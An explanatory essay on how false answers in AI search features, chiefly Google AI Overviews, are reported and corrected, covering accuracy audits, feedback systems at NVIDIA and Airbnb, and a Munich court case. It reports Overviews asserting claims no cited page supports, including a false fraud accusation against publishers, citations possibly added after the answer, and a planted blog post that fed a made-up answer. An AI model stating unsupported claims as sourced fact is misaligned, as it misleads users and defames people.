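# User error reports and the correction of AI search answers

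## What an AI search answer is and what it means to correct one

An AI answer feature is the part of a search engine or assistant that answers a query in generated text, whereas older search engines only listed links. ChatGPT search is one example, but the most widely used is probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its ordinary search results. Google said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026) that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users a month.

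Some AI search answers are false. Companies invite users to report mistakes, usually with a thumbs-down button, and say these reports help to steadily improve the product. Critics think false answers change mostly when the press or a court gets involved. Judging between these views is hard without knowing how an answer is produced, because that determines which repairs are possible. Defining what counts as a repair beforehand also helps.

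### From query to answer

Google's software first determines whether to show an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an Overview should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google tries to keep Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and often from breaking news. It does not publish the exact rules, so outsiders have to infer them from how often Overviews appear. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of political queries but 26.6% of health queries,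 so Google's caution about sensitive topics is at least uneven.

Next the software gathers pages. The general technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is to fetch documents first and then have a language model write an answer from them. Google's guide for website owners also describes query fan-out, in which the model sends several related searches at once. For someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, these might include searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Query fan-out is probably one reason the pages behind an Overview differ from the results underneath it. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 29.8% of the domains that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

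A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the text, with help from the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. The Overview also includes links, which Google presents as support for the text.

It is unclear whether the model drew on the linked pages. Oumi, an AI start-up that has tested Overviews, concedes that outsiders cannot know exactly what text Google feeds to Gemini. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of health answers, raises the possibility that the system writes a response first and then looks for citations that agree with it. If so, correcting the cited page might not change the answer.

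### Where a correction can go in

A source fix means changing, excluding or demoting the web page from which a false answer came. Sometimes this seems to be the right remedy. An April 2026 New York Times article, which also ran in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), describes several errors, including one that was caused deliberately. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on that post. Removing the post would presumably remove the answer too.

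Most cases are more complicated. Google's Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, one had no date, one was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. It isn't clear which of them should be fixed, and the person who spots the error usually doesn't own the page. An owner who edits it has to wait for Google to visit again, which takes from several days to several months according to Google's *AI features and your website*, though owners can request a new visit. Since June 2026 Google has also been testing a switch that withdraws a site from its generative features. According to PPC Land, the choice is binary, only some owners have it so far, and sites are included by default.

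Some errors don't come from the source. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of his induction, below a link to the organisation's own website, which lists him. The website was already right, so editing it would not obviously have helped. Some statistical evidence points the same way. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how well it scored against physicians' criteria, and Overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest. They could not tell whether the model was relying on its training, whether the sources were themselves poor, or whether the links were added after the answer was written. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the quality of sources and the fidelity of claims were largely independent. Fixing a source can repair an error that the model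 copied from it, but nobody seems to know what share of errors are copied.

Google can also change which pages retrieval passes to the model. It did this after the feature's American launch in May 2024, when users shared an Overview recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza and another about how many rocks to eat. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from that month, Google traced advice like the glue recommendation to jokes on discussion forums. The rock answer came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and almost nothing else on the web addressed the question. Google responded by limiting satire and by limiting forum content in answers where it could mislead. Such changes affect many queries at once, including ones nobody has typed yet, but they cannot stop the model from misreading a good page. Limiting forum content also has a drawback, because forums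 hold a lot of useful first-hand experience.

The least precise tool is suppression, which stops the feature from showing any generated answer for a query or topic. Google also used this in 2024, for nonsensical queries and some health queries. Suppression removes the false statement without supplying the true one, and it also removes any correct Overviews on the topic. A block that works for one phrasing may well miss another, because wording alone can move the chance of an Overview from under 10% to over 60%.

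An output filter acts later, on the finished text. Google says it designs its systems to keep content that violates its policies from appearing and removes what gets through. In 2024 it counted such violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with Overviews. That figure measures policy violations, not factual errors. The policies deal with harmful or obscene material, so a filter for such material would not be expected to catch a wrong museum date.

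The last place to correct an answer is the model's training. Google says that for AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, it uses reinforcement learning to reward statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Training can improve answers on every subject, but it is poorly suited to fixing a single fact, and a new model can be better in one respect and worse in another.

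Google says it prefers broad repairs, and wrote in 2024 that it doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one. This policy is sensible, but it makes the effect of any single report very hard to see. A report might contribute to a general improvement while the answer that prompted it stays wrong, or the answer might change because of an unrelated update.

### Five tests of a correction

Someone who reports an error, searches again and finds it gone has learned rather little. There are five separate things to check:

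1. The exact query no longer gives the error.
2. The new answer is right.
3. Rephrased versions of the query get right answers too.
4. The repair lasts.
5. The company's other products are right as well.

Suppression can pass the first test but not the second. This matters little for a question like the one about rocks, where giving no answer is arguably the best response, but it matters more when someone needs a medical fact. For the first test, a tester has to repeat the search, because Google may give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart, and one clean result could be luck. Answers also change over weeks without any report, which researchers call churn, and any test of whether a report caused a change has to account for it.

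Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently when a question is rephrased, as with "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" The fourth test is hard because the underlying model keeps changing. PPC Land reports that AI Mode moved from a custom version of Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 in May 2025 and later added Gemini 3 Pro as an option. A correction that depends on how one model behaves may not last once that model is replaced.

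The fifth test matters even within a single company. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, a Google employee describes Overviews as built on top of the older retrieval and ranking system, and AI Mode as running on its own newer infrastructure. AI Mode also answers far more queries, so an error that Google has suppressed in Overviews could still appear in AI Mode. On phones, a user can go from one to the other by typing a follow-up question.

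Recurrence is the return of a corrected error, whether for the same query, for a rephrased one, or in another product. A change to the source or to retrieval is more likely to prevent it than suppression, because several products draw on the same index of web pages. This is a guess based on the design, and only repeated searching can confirm it in a given case.

### Routes for a complaint

The easiest way to seek a correction is the feedback button. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to click the thumbs-down and pick a category of problem. A complainant can also send a more formal legal notice, often through a lawyer or a dedicated form, arguing that the answer breaks the law, for example by defaming someone. Journalists can put a false answer to the company's press office and ask for comment. Regulators can open an inquiry, and Google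 mentioned its dealings with Britain's Competition and Markets Authority when it announced the switch for website owners. Complainants can also go to court. In June 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported a ruling against the company.

People often use more than one of these at once. A false answer that leads to a lawsuit has usually also attracted some publicity, and ordinary users may have been reporting it with the button the whole time.

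### How often the answers are wrong

The best-known estimate of how often Google's AI Overviews are correct comes from the New York Times and Oumi. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Overviews answered 85% correctly in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

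The share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported. This is the mixed result of a model change mentioned above. It is bad for error reporting because users who can't confirm an answer from its links will struggle to notice that it is false.

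Google disputed the study. Ortiz gives the company's fullest reply in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. Google complained that Oumi used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and asked questions unlike those people actually ask. The first complaint seems the weakest, at least for correctness, because the grading model had a known answer to compare against.

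Checking an answer against a key is much easier than judging it without one. Judging whether pages support a claim is the harder kind of task, and Oumi's manual check of it covered only a small sample, including 25 accurate Overviews. Oumi responds to concerns about errors in the benchmark by saying that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a cleaned-up version made by Google.

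The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is stronger. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had failed, which raises the error rate. Oumi also retried searches several times when no Overview appeared, so its sample may include questions that Google often declines to answer. But Oumi graded only the fact that each question asked for, so it could miss other errors in an Overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date. The 91% therefore measures accuracy on hard trivia and is an unreliable guide to everyday searches. The six-point improvement is more reliable because both rounds used the same benchmark.

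Xu and colleagues, who first circulated their audit in May 2026, used trending queries and tested instead whether the cited pages support what the Overview asserts. They split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The model marked 11.0% as unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other.

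That 11.0% figure may be too high. The researchers did not read the social media and video pages that many Overviews cite. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Pages about weather forecasts and school closures were also a problem because they had changed by the time the researchers collected them. The figure also doesn't directly measure false answers, since an unsupported claim can be true and a supported one can repeat a page's mistake.

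Estimates of how often sources support health claims depend heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of health claims, but they checked only 74 Overviews. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions, many of them long and complicated. Using a different checking model, they estimated that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements, with a range of 45% to 69%. Perhaps their most worrying finding is that, where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made at least one such claim. Most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, though, were for omissions, which are awkward to report when no sentence on the screen is wrong.

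Press coverage of the Oumi study often converted its percentages into much more dramatic counts, such as TechSpot's figure of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. Google's 5 trillion searches a year come to about 570 million an hour, and the figure assumes that a tenth of them produce a wrong answer. But this treats every search as if it produced an Overview, and only 13.7% of those in the audit by Xu and colleagues did. Combining that rate with Oumi's 9% error rate lowers the total to about 7 million an hour. This estimate is still only illustrative, because it applies an error rate from deliberately hard questions to ordinary searches, and an Overview rate from trending queries, half of them about sport, to all searches.

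Seven million false answers an hour would still be a lot, but the value of reporting depends more on the number of distinct errors than on how often Google shows them. One false answer to a popular query might be shown thousands of times, and a single repair would remove it everywhere. The same number of false answers spread across rare queries would need either a broad repair or thousands of separate reports. None of these researchers measured how the errors divide between popular and rare queries.

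## The companies' case: how reports are collected and used

The best argument for error reports is that testing before launch doesn't catch every bad answer. Before Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024, it had people try to provoke bad answers, ran samples of typical queries, and showed the feature on a share of real search traffic. Volunteers had also tried it in Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental features. Bad answers still got through, and Google wrote afterwards that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

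Some arithmetic supports this. If a fault occurs with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. For a fault that affects one query in 7 million, the upper limit Google gave in 2024 for breaches of its content policies, a tester would need about 21 million different queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Google handles that many searches in a little over two minutes, although many of those are repeats or produce no Overview.

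Google's preference for broad repairs makes each report more useful. If someone complains about an Overview that took a joke literally, engineers can improve how the system handles jokes, which also helps people whose queries nobody has reported.

I think this is a good argument for collecting reports, but it depends on users noticing faults and bothering to report them, and on the company using the reports well.

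### What happens to a thumbs-down

Google describes the first few steps on its help page for AI Overviews. The user clicks the thumbs-down labeled "Bad overview" at the bottom of the Overview, clicks "Report a problem" and picks a category. The user can then add details in a text field, which Google recommends, and click Submit. The user can also send feedback through a three-dot menu at the top right of the Overview.

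Google wants people to use the thumbs-down for anything unhelpful, inaccurate, biased or otherwise problematic, so a click alone doesn't show whether an answer was false or just unhelpful. The category the user picks narrows this down, but the text field is probably the most useful part, because there the user can say which sentence is wrong and what the right answer is.

Google also receives the user's most recent query and its search results, presumably including the Overview. This gives reports an advantage over complaints on social media. The same query can produce a different answer a moment later, so an engineer who has only the query may not be able to reproduce the error. Reports sent through the button are also much harder to fake than screenshots. In May 2024 Google complained that people were sharing a large number of fake screenshots, including some that showed dangerous advice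 about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and said those Overviews had never appeared.

Google says it uses feedback, along with other data such as what people search for, to develop and improve generative AI in Search and the machine learning behind it. It mentions "user feedback and human reviews" as ways to evaluate the quality of results, and says trained reviewers see and annotate some data. It does not say what fraction of reports a person reads, or whether that person checks the disputed fact.

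There's no public evidence that the reviewers who investigate complaints are Google's search quality raters, whose known job is to score search results by following a manual. There are about 16,000 of these contractors, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google uses their scores to test and train its ranking systems, and no single score changes a page's ranking.

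A podcast remark by Robby Stein of Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences*, offers another hint. Stein said that Google calls it a "loss" when an AI answer mixes up information. If Google counts user-reported mistakes as losses, one report could become a test for every later version of the system, which would be a good use of it even though the person who sent it would never know.

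Google doesn't promise a reply to a user who reports an error. Its privacy rules would also make replying difficult, because it disconnects the data that reviewers see from users' accounts and uses automated tools to remove identifying details. A reviewer would apparently have no way to ask what the user meant or tell them about a repair. The user can search again, but a changed answer could be ordinary variation rather than a response to the report.

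### Removing an answer and changing the system

Google treats harmful answers differently from answers that are merely false. AI Overviews have to follow the general content policies for Search, plus some of the rules for features such as autocomplete and featured snippets (boxed extracts from web pages). Google says it takes action when an Overview breaks these policies. In 2024 it described "established processes" for removing such responses and said it was monitoring feedback and external reports. A single report of a violation could plausibly lead to a removal. Complaints that an answer is unlawful go through a separate legal form.

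For ordinary errors, Google says only that it learns "from examples and feedback" when it looks for broad fixes. A user who reports that an answer gives the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum therefore gives Google an example to learn from, but Google has not promised to correct the year.

Organisations that complain directly seem to get the same treatment. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected that Google's results were turning its fact checks into a jumble of words under its own name. Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* reports Google's reply that when features misinterpret web content or miss some context, "we use those examples to improve". AARP, an American organisation for older people, got nearly the same sentence when it asked about AI Overviews, according to its *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*. The Conversation also got nearly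 the same sentence for an article that the Australian research centre ADM+S Centre republished. The article reported an Overview with a source that linked to a conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon.

Google's stock reply is almost impossible to check. Google may well have used all of these examples, but if Full Fact's pages still look garbled a year later, it can truthfully say that it used the example to improve something else.

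Google has occasionally published a figure that makes a broad repair easier to judge. When someone searched for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", a featured snippet gave the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, as if Snoopy had killed him. Google trained its systems to recognise questions with false premises, and said this reduced featured snippets in such cases by 40%. The repair was partial, since it left 60% of those snippets in place and worked by withholding an answer. Google described the example only as "a recent search", so it may have come from a user's report or from one of its own employees.

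Google can also act against the source. In May 2026 it clarified that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, although PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that this added no new rules. The change matters most for deliberate manipulation and offers little help when the model has misread a legitimate page.

### Glue, rocks and the repairs of May 2024

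Both Google's defenders and its critics can cite the glue and rocks episode. It began within about two weeks of the American launch, and Google had made more than a dozen technical changes before the end of the month, which is quick for a system this large.

Google denied that the model had generally been making things up. It blamed misread queries, misread nuances of language on web pages, and a shortage of good information on some topics. The question about rocks was an example of this shortage, which Google calls a data void. Hardly anyone had asked that question before the screenshots went viral.

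This explanation seems right for the answers about rocks and glue. But Google also wrote that it had built AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results. Two years later, an audit by Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support about a tenth of claims, which suggests that Google has often fallen short of that aim.

Google published a sample of its repairs, which addressed the causes fairly directly. The company limited satire and forum content, suppressed Overviews for nonsensical queries and some health queries, and restricted them for other queries where they were proving less helpful.

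Most of these changes make Overviews rarer or narrow the material they draw on. Google was vaguest about the remaining cause, in which the model misinterprets a good page. It said that it had worked quickly on a small number of these cases, through better algorithms or policy removals, but gave no details. This is unfortunate, because website owners can do less about misinterpretation than about the other causes.

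There is some evidence that the lessons lasted. Ten months later, in its March 2025 document, Google said it had rolled out improvements to keep Overviews away from data voids and was extending its protections against satire to AI Mode, then a new experiment. Extending a fix to a second product is what we would expect if the companies' case is right, although Google published no figures on how well it worked there.

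It's much less clear that the thumbs-down button had anything to do with it. Google wrote its explanation "given the attention AI Overviews received", and the examples it discussed were circulating on social media. It had announced an experimental version of the feature in May 2023, so volunteers had about a year to find the problem with satire. Perhaps none of them asked a question unusual enough to expose it, which would support Google's point about millions of users. Or perhaps some did and reported the result, but Google didn't act until the screenshots spread. Google could settle this by checking its records for early reports about satire.

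Google also noticed new nonsensical searches that seemed to be "aimed at producing erroneous results". Some of the people trying to embarrass the company this way were apparently among those who exposed the most errors that month.

### What a website owner can do

Complaints sometimes come from the owner of a page that an Overview has misrepresented. In November 2026 Google published guidance for these owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers how Google selects links and checks responses, and what to do about misattributed content. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) lists sections on best practices for accurate attribution and on troubleshooting and reporting issues.

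The guidance also helps explain how a page gets into an Overview. According to Schwartz, Google gives the model snippets from the ranked results.

If the model works mainly from snippets, it could miss an important qualification further down the page. A page owner might reduce this risk by putting the qualification in the same sentence as the claim. I infer this from the design and don't know of any test of it. The guidance also doesn't resolve the earlier question of whether the cited page always influenced the answer.

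The switch that lets site owners opt out of Google's AI features, which only some of them had in June, finished rolling out worldwide on 31 August 2026, according to DesignRush, along with a new performance report. The report breaks down appearances in those features by page, country, device and date, down to the hour. It doesn't break them down by query or include the wording of the answers, so owners can't use it to find out whether an AI Overview misquoted their page.

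Google's new feedback route for ranking updates works on the same principle as the thumbs-down. Site owners can report problems with a particular update by using its hashtag, according to *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (Schwartz, 2026). Engineers use these reports to find systemic issues, and individual sites can't use the route to appeal. Britain is apparently an exception, with a new appeal route mentioned in *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* (Southern, 2026). So Google can offer something closer to individual review, at least for ranking in one country.

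### NVIDIA's 495 complaints

AI systems used inside companies can show the whole process, from complaint to repair to measured result. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA used feedback on NVInfo, an internal assistant available to more than 30,000 employees. A data flywheel is a cycle in which using a product generates data that improves it.

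NVInfo is a retrieval system with several stages. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven "experts", such as those for company policies and cafeteria menus. Other components rephrase the question, fetch documents, rank them and write an answer with citations. For every response, NVIDIA logs the intermediate steps, including the chosen expert, the rephrased question and the retrieved documents. Engineers who receive a complaint can therefore look for the stage that failed.

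Over three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. Each week about 800 people used the system and asked around 2,000 different questions, so by my rough calculation one question in 50 got a thumbs-down. Shukla and colleagues consider this participation low and warn that it biases the sample. They also found that users often left no explanation, and sometimes misidentified the cause of the problem when they did.

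The team traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the router. In one case, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada offers, and the router sent the question to the expert on public holidays instead of the one on policies. The team estimated that about 16 more complaints came from bad rephrasing. In one of these, the system expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate and Site Services."

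To repair the router, the team had a language model look for misrouted questions. It flagged 140, of which 32 were actually misrouted (the paper doesn't reconcile this with the count of 26). The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, apparently the ones with a thumbs-up, and removed duplicates. They trained a much smaller model on 60% of the result, and this new router scored 96% on the rest.

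The old router also scored 96%, so by this measure NVIDIA's new model is no more accurate. It is cheaper and faster, though, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and a routing time of 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The feedback was still useful, since the small model scored only 14% before training.

Rephrasing did improve, from 73.8% to 77.5%. The team read 250 of the complaints and found 10 rephrasing errors. They picked four and had a very large language model generate 5,000 artificial examples from them, most for training and some for testing. The 3.7-point gain was therefore measured on artificial questions modelled on four real ones, and may not carry over to what employees ask.

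Both of the reported questions above now get good answers, which no one can usually confirm after a report to a search engine. However, the repairs targeted only about 42 of the 495 complaints. The other 453, or 91.5%, had different causes, and Shukla and colleagues say that retrieval, ranking and answer generation need further work.

### Airbnb's support staff

Airbnb got larger gains by asking far fewer people for much richer feedback. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with 40 human customer support agents who used a language model to help draft replies to guests and hosts in the United States. The agents gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each.

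For each case, the system showed the agent two suggested replies. The agent chose the better one and said by how much, recorded whether they had used it and why, scored the relevance of the documents behind it, and named any document the system should have found. Reports of missing documents are especially valuable because engineers can learn from them what a good answer would have needed, rather than only that something went wrong, as with a thumbs-down.

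Airbnb then used this feedback to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Its older method, in which annotators worked through past conversations separately, took three months for each update, and the new one takes weeks. The results, on a test set drawn from the agents' own annotations, were:

| Measure | Before | Older method | Agents' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
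| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Agreement with human choice of citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Every measure improved, and agents also used the system's suggestions 4.5% more often. However, the middle column shows that the older method could achieve more than half of the gain in correctness, so the live feedback accounts for only the rest, plus the faster updates. Testing on the same kind of data as the new training set may also have favoured the new method a little.

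Even trained staff produced feedback that needed a lot of cleaning. An automatic filter discarded 14.3% of the examples before Airbnb trained the retrieval and ranking models, and 34.5% before it trained the model that writes replies. Without the filter, the share of relevant documents in the top 75 fell to 0.670, no better than with the older method. If a third of the examples from paid specialists are unsuitable for training a writing model, a search company would presumably have to discard much more of the feedback it gets from the public.

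In a separate experiment with about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with agents' notes about missing documents 76.5% of the time when the agents wrote them during the conversation, and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. Timing made little difference for other kinds of feedback. The result is mildly encouraging for search engines, since their feedback buttons sit right below the answer.

### Why open web search is harder

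These two systems show that feedback can improve generated answers, but both had big advantages over a search engine. NVIDIA and Airbnb control their documents, so if a vacation policy is out of date, someone at the company can rewrite it. A question about vacation days also usually has an authoritative answer, which a colleague knows. Google has to work with pages it doesn't own, and those pages may disagree with each other.

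The people giving feedback have different motives too. An NVIDIA employee has little reason to lie about a cafeteria menu. On the open web, a business might report an accurate Overview because it mentions bad reviews, and a political campaign could organise thousands of supporters to do the same. A search company that changed answers automatically whenever enough people complained would be easy to manipulate, so some of Google's caution about individual reports is probably justified.

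Search engines do have the advantage of scale. If one in 10,000 of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews each month sent a single report, Google would receive 250,000 reports a month, enough to reveal patterns that NVIDIA could never have seen in 495. But Shukla and colleagues found that reading just 250 complaints by hand took too long to be workable at scale. Google would have to rely on software to sort its reports, and a report about a rare error might never reach a person.

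### The numbers Google doesn't publish

Google has published how many people use AI Overviews and how rarely the overviews broke its content policies in 2024, but not how many error reports it receives, what share it acts on, or how long a repair takes. In its 2025 document, Google says it has "dramatically improved" the quality of responses since the Labs experiment, with major gains in factuality, but it gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of reports from that of better models. Oumi's tests also found an improvement, but it came after a change of model.

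There are some fair excuses for not publishing figures on reports and repairs. A raw count of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could rise when answers get worse, more people use the feature, or someone organises a campaign. Repair time is hard to define if engineers fix a whole class of errors at once. Google might also worry that detailed figures would help people manipulate the system.

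Google could still publish a simpler statistic. Each month it could take a random sample of reported answers, have someone identify the false ones, and search for the same queries again 30 days later. It could then publish the share of these queries that now produced a correct answer, still produced a wrong one, or no longer produced an Overview. This wouldn't prove that the reports caused the changes, but it would show how often a user who reports a false answer can expect to see a true one a month later.

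## The critics' case: what court files show about reports of false answers

If error reports work, they should work best for people whom an AI answer has falsely accused of a crime. These people know the truth, can point to the exact sentence and have strong reason to keep complaining, sometimes with a lawyer's help. Yet several say that Google kept showing false claims about them long after they complained. Critics can reasonably doubt that someone who only clicks a thumbs-down will get an answer corrected.

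Court files are useful because they often give the dates of complaints and of Google's replies, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. But most of them contain untested allegations. Of the five main cases against Google, only one, in Munich, has produced a ruling on whether the disputed statements were false, and that ruling is preliminary.

### Two publishers and a scam warning

The best-documented case is 26 O 869/26 at Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026). The plaintiffs were a publishing house with 12 brands, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines as GeraMond.

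On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". According to the Overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions they hadn't knowingly taken out, and often changed its name. The text also falsely linked the publishers to two companies and included advice for customers on how to resist demands for payment. Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" when users typed the shop's name. A second search on 26 January produced a similar answer, with new details about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages.

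Both Overviews cited a law firm's article warning about a different business. The model had apparently applied the warning to another company with a similar name. This kind of error is hard to fix by correcting the source. The article didn't mention the publishers, so its owner had nothing to correct.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email. They demanded that Google stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it appeared again. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a search still produced an Overview that was similar in its main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the letter, Google asked for more information.

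The answer improved at some point, presumably after 10 February, but the judgment doesn't give the date. New Overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This was a good correction for that query, since Google replaced the false statement with a true one instead of just suppressing the Overview.

Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text, and that it had therefore met any duty to check. This doesn't show that the complaint prompted the revision. Google may have used the complaint as an example for the system to learn from, or the text may have changed for unrelated reasons. The text had already changed once in January, within six days and before anyone had complained.

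Google also said that the complaint was inadequate. It argued that it had to act only if a notice revealed a violation that was obvious at first sight, and that neither the letter nor the form did. Google said it couldn't know whether the publishers had links to the other companies, and that the lawyers hadn't explained why the rest of the text was untrue. It also pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service.

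Part of this defence is reasonable. A fraudulent business could send Google the same letter, and users would be worse off if Google removed scam warnings whenever their targets objected. But Google could have opened the article it cited and looked for the publishers' names. The court also noted that Google could compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and hadn't done so even after the complaints.

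Such checks also wouldn't necessarily need many staff, since a language model can do them in bulk, as one did in the audit by Xu and colleagues. An accusation of fraud that none of the sources supports should probably come down while someone investigates, even though it may be true.

### Why the court held Google liable

German law distinguishes between those who cause an infringement and those who only contribute to it. Those who cause it are liable even if they weren't at fault. Search engines have traditionally counted as contributors, because they link to pages that other people write. Under a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine has to act on a link only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google wanted the Munich court to apply the same rule to AI Overviews.

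The court refused, and treated the Overviews as Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* details the court's reasoning. The Overviews reworded and restructured the search results, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also worried that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones might have no remedy, since the publishers couldn't sue the law firm over statements it had never made.

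The 2018 decision rested partly on the grounds that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that checking every page in advance would be impossible. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied, because ordinary links already make the web manageable and Google controls the system that writes the Overviews. Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

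Google's lawyers also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared people who read only the Overview to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a false front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if readers could learn more inside. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

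If an Overview is Google's own statement, Google is responsible for it from the moment it appears, whether or not anyone has complained. The court considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check an Overview only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide on it because the publishers had complained through two channels. It rejected the idea that Google should have to act only on obvious violations.

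The publishers also had an advantage that ordinary complainants lack. Most of the factual claims could seriously damage their reputation, so Google had to show that those claims were true, and a few reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. The publishers supplied a sworn statement about the alleged links to the two other companies, and Google didn't seriously contest it.

They still didn't win on every point. The court let stand the statement that they worked with a debt collection agency, because it wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and they hadn't shown it was false. It rejected another request because the disputed sentence appeared in neither Overview. So even a successful lawsuit is an incomplete way to correct an answer, and it doesn't help someone who has only noticed that an answer gives the wrong opening year for a museum.

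### The risk that a false answer comes back

By the time of the judgment on 28 May, Google was no longer showing the disputed text, and it argued that the publishers therefore didn't need an injunction. The court accepted that the text had gone "for now" but granted most of the injunction. Google hadn't signed the undertaking to pay a penalty, and by its own account, nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again.

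In *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the German law firm SKW Schwarz takes this to mean that switching off one answer isn't enough, because the AI is a "black box". That seems slightly too broad, since a signed undertaking could have removed the legal risk without any technical change. The court also didn't measure how likely the statements were to return when it decided that Google, which runs the system, should bear that risk.

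The injunction is nevertheless a stronger remedy than a typical suppression. It covers the statements themselves, whatever the query, so Google couldn't comply just by blocking one combination of search terms. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. However, the injunction refers to AI Overviews, and it's unclear whether it would cover the same claim in AI Mode.

The publishers waited 115 days from their letter to the judgment, even though they had used a procedure meant for urgent cases. The Overview changed after lawyers became involved but before the court ordered anything, and the court added a penalty if the old claims returned. The case therefore only partly supports the critics' view that answers change mainly under outside pressure.

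The ruling may not last. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and no appeal decision seems to be public yet. In a statement quoted in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), Google said it invests heavily in the quality of Overviews so that the "vast majority" provide accurate information. This statement does not contradict any of the publishers' allegations.

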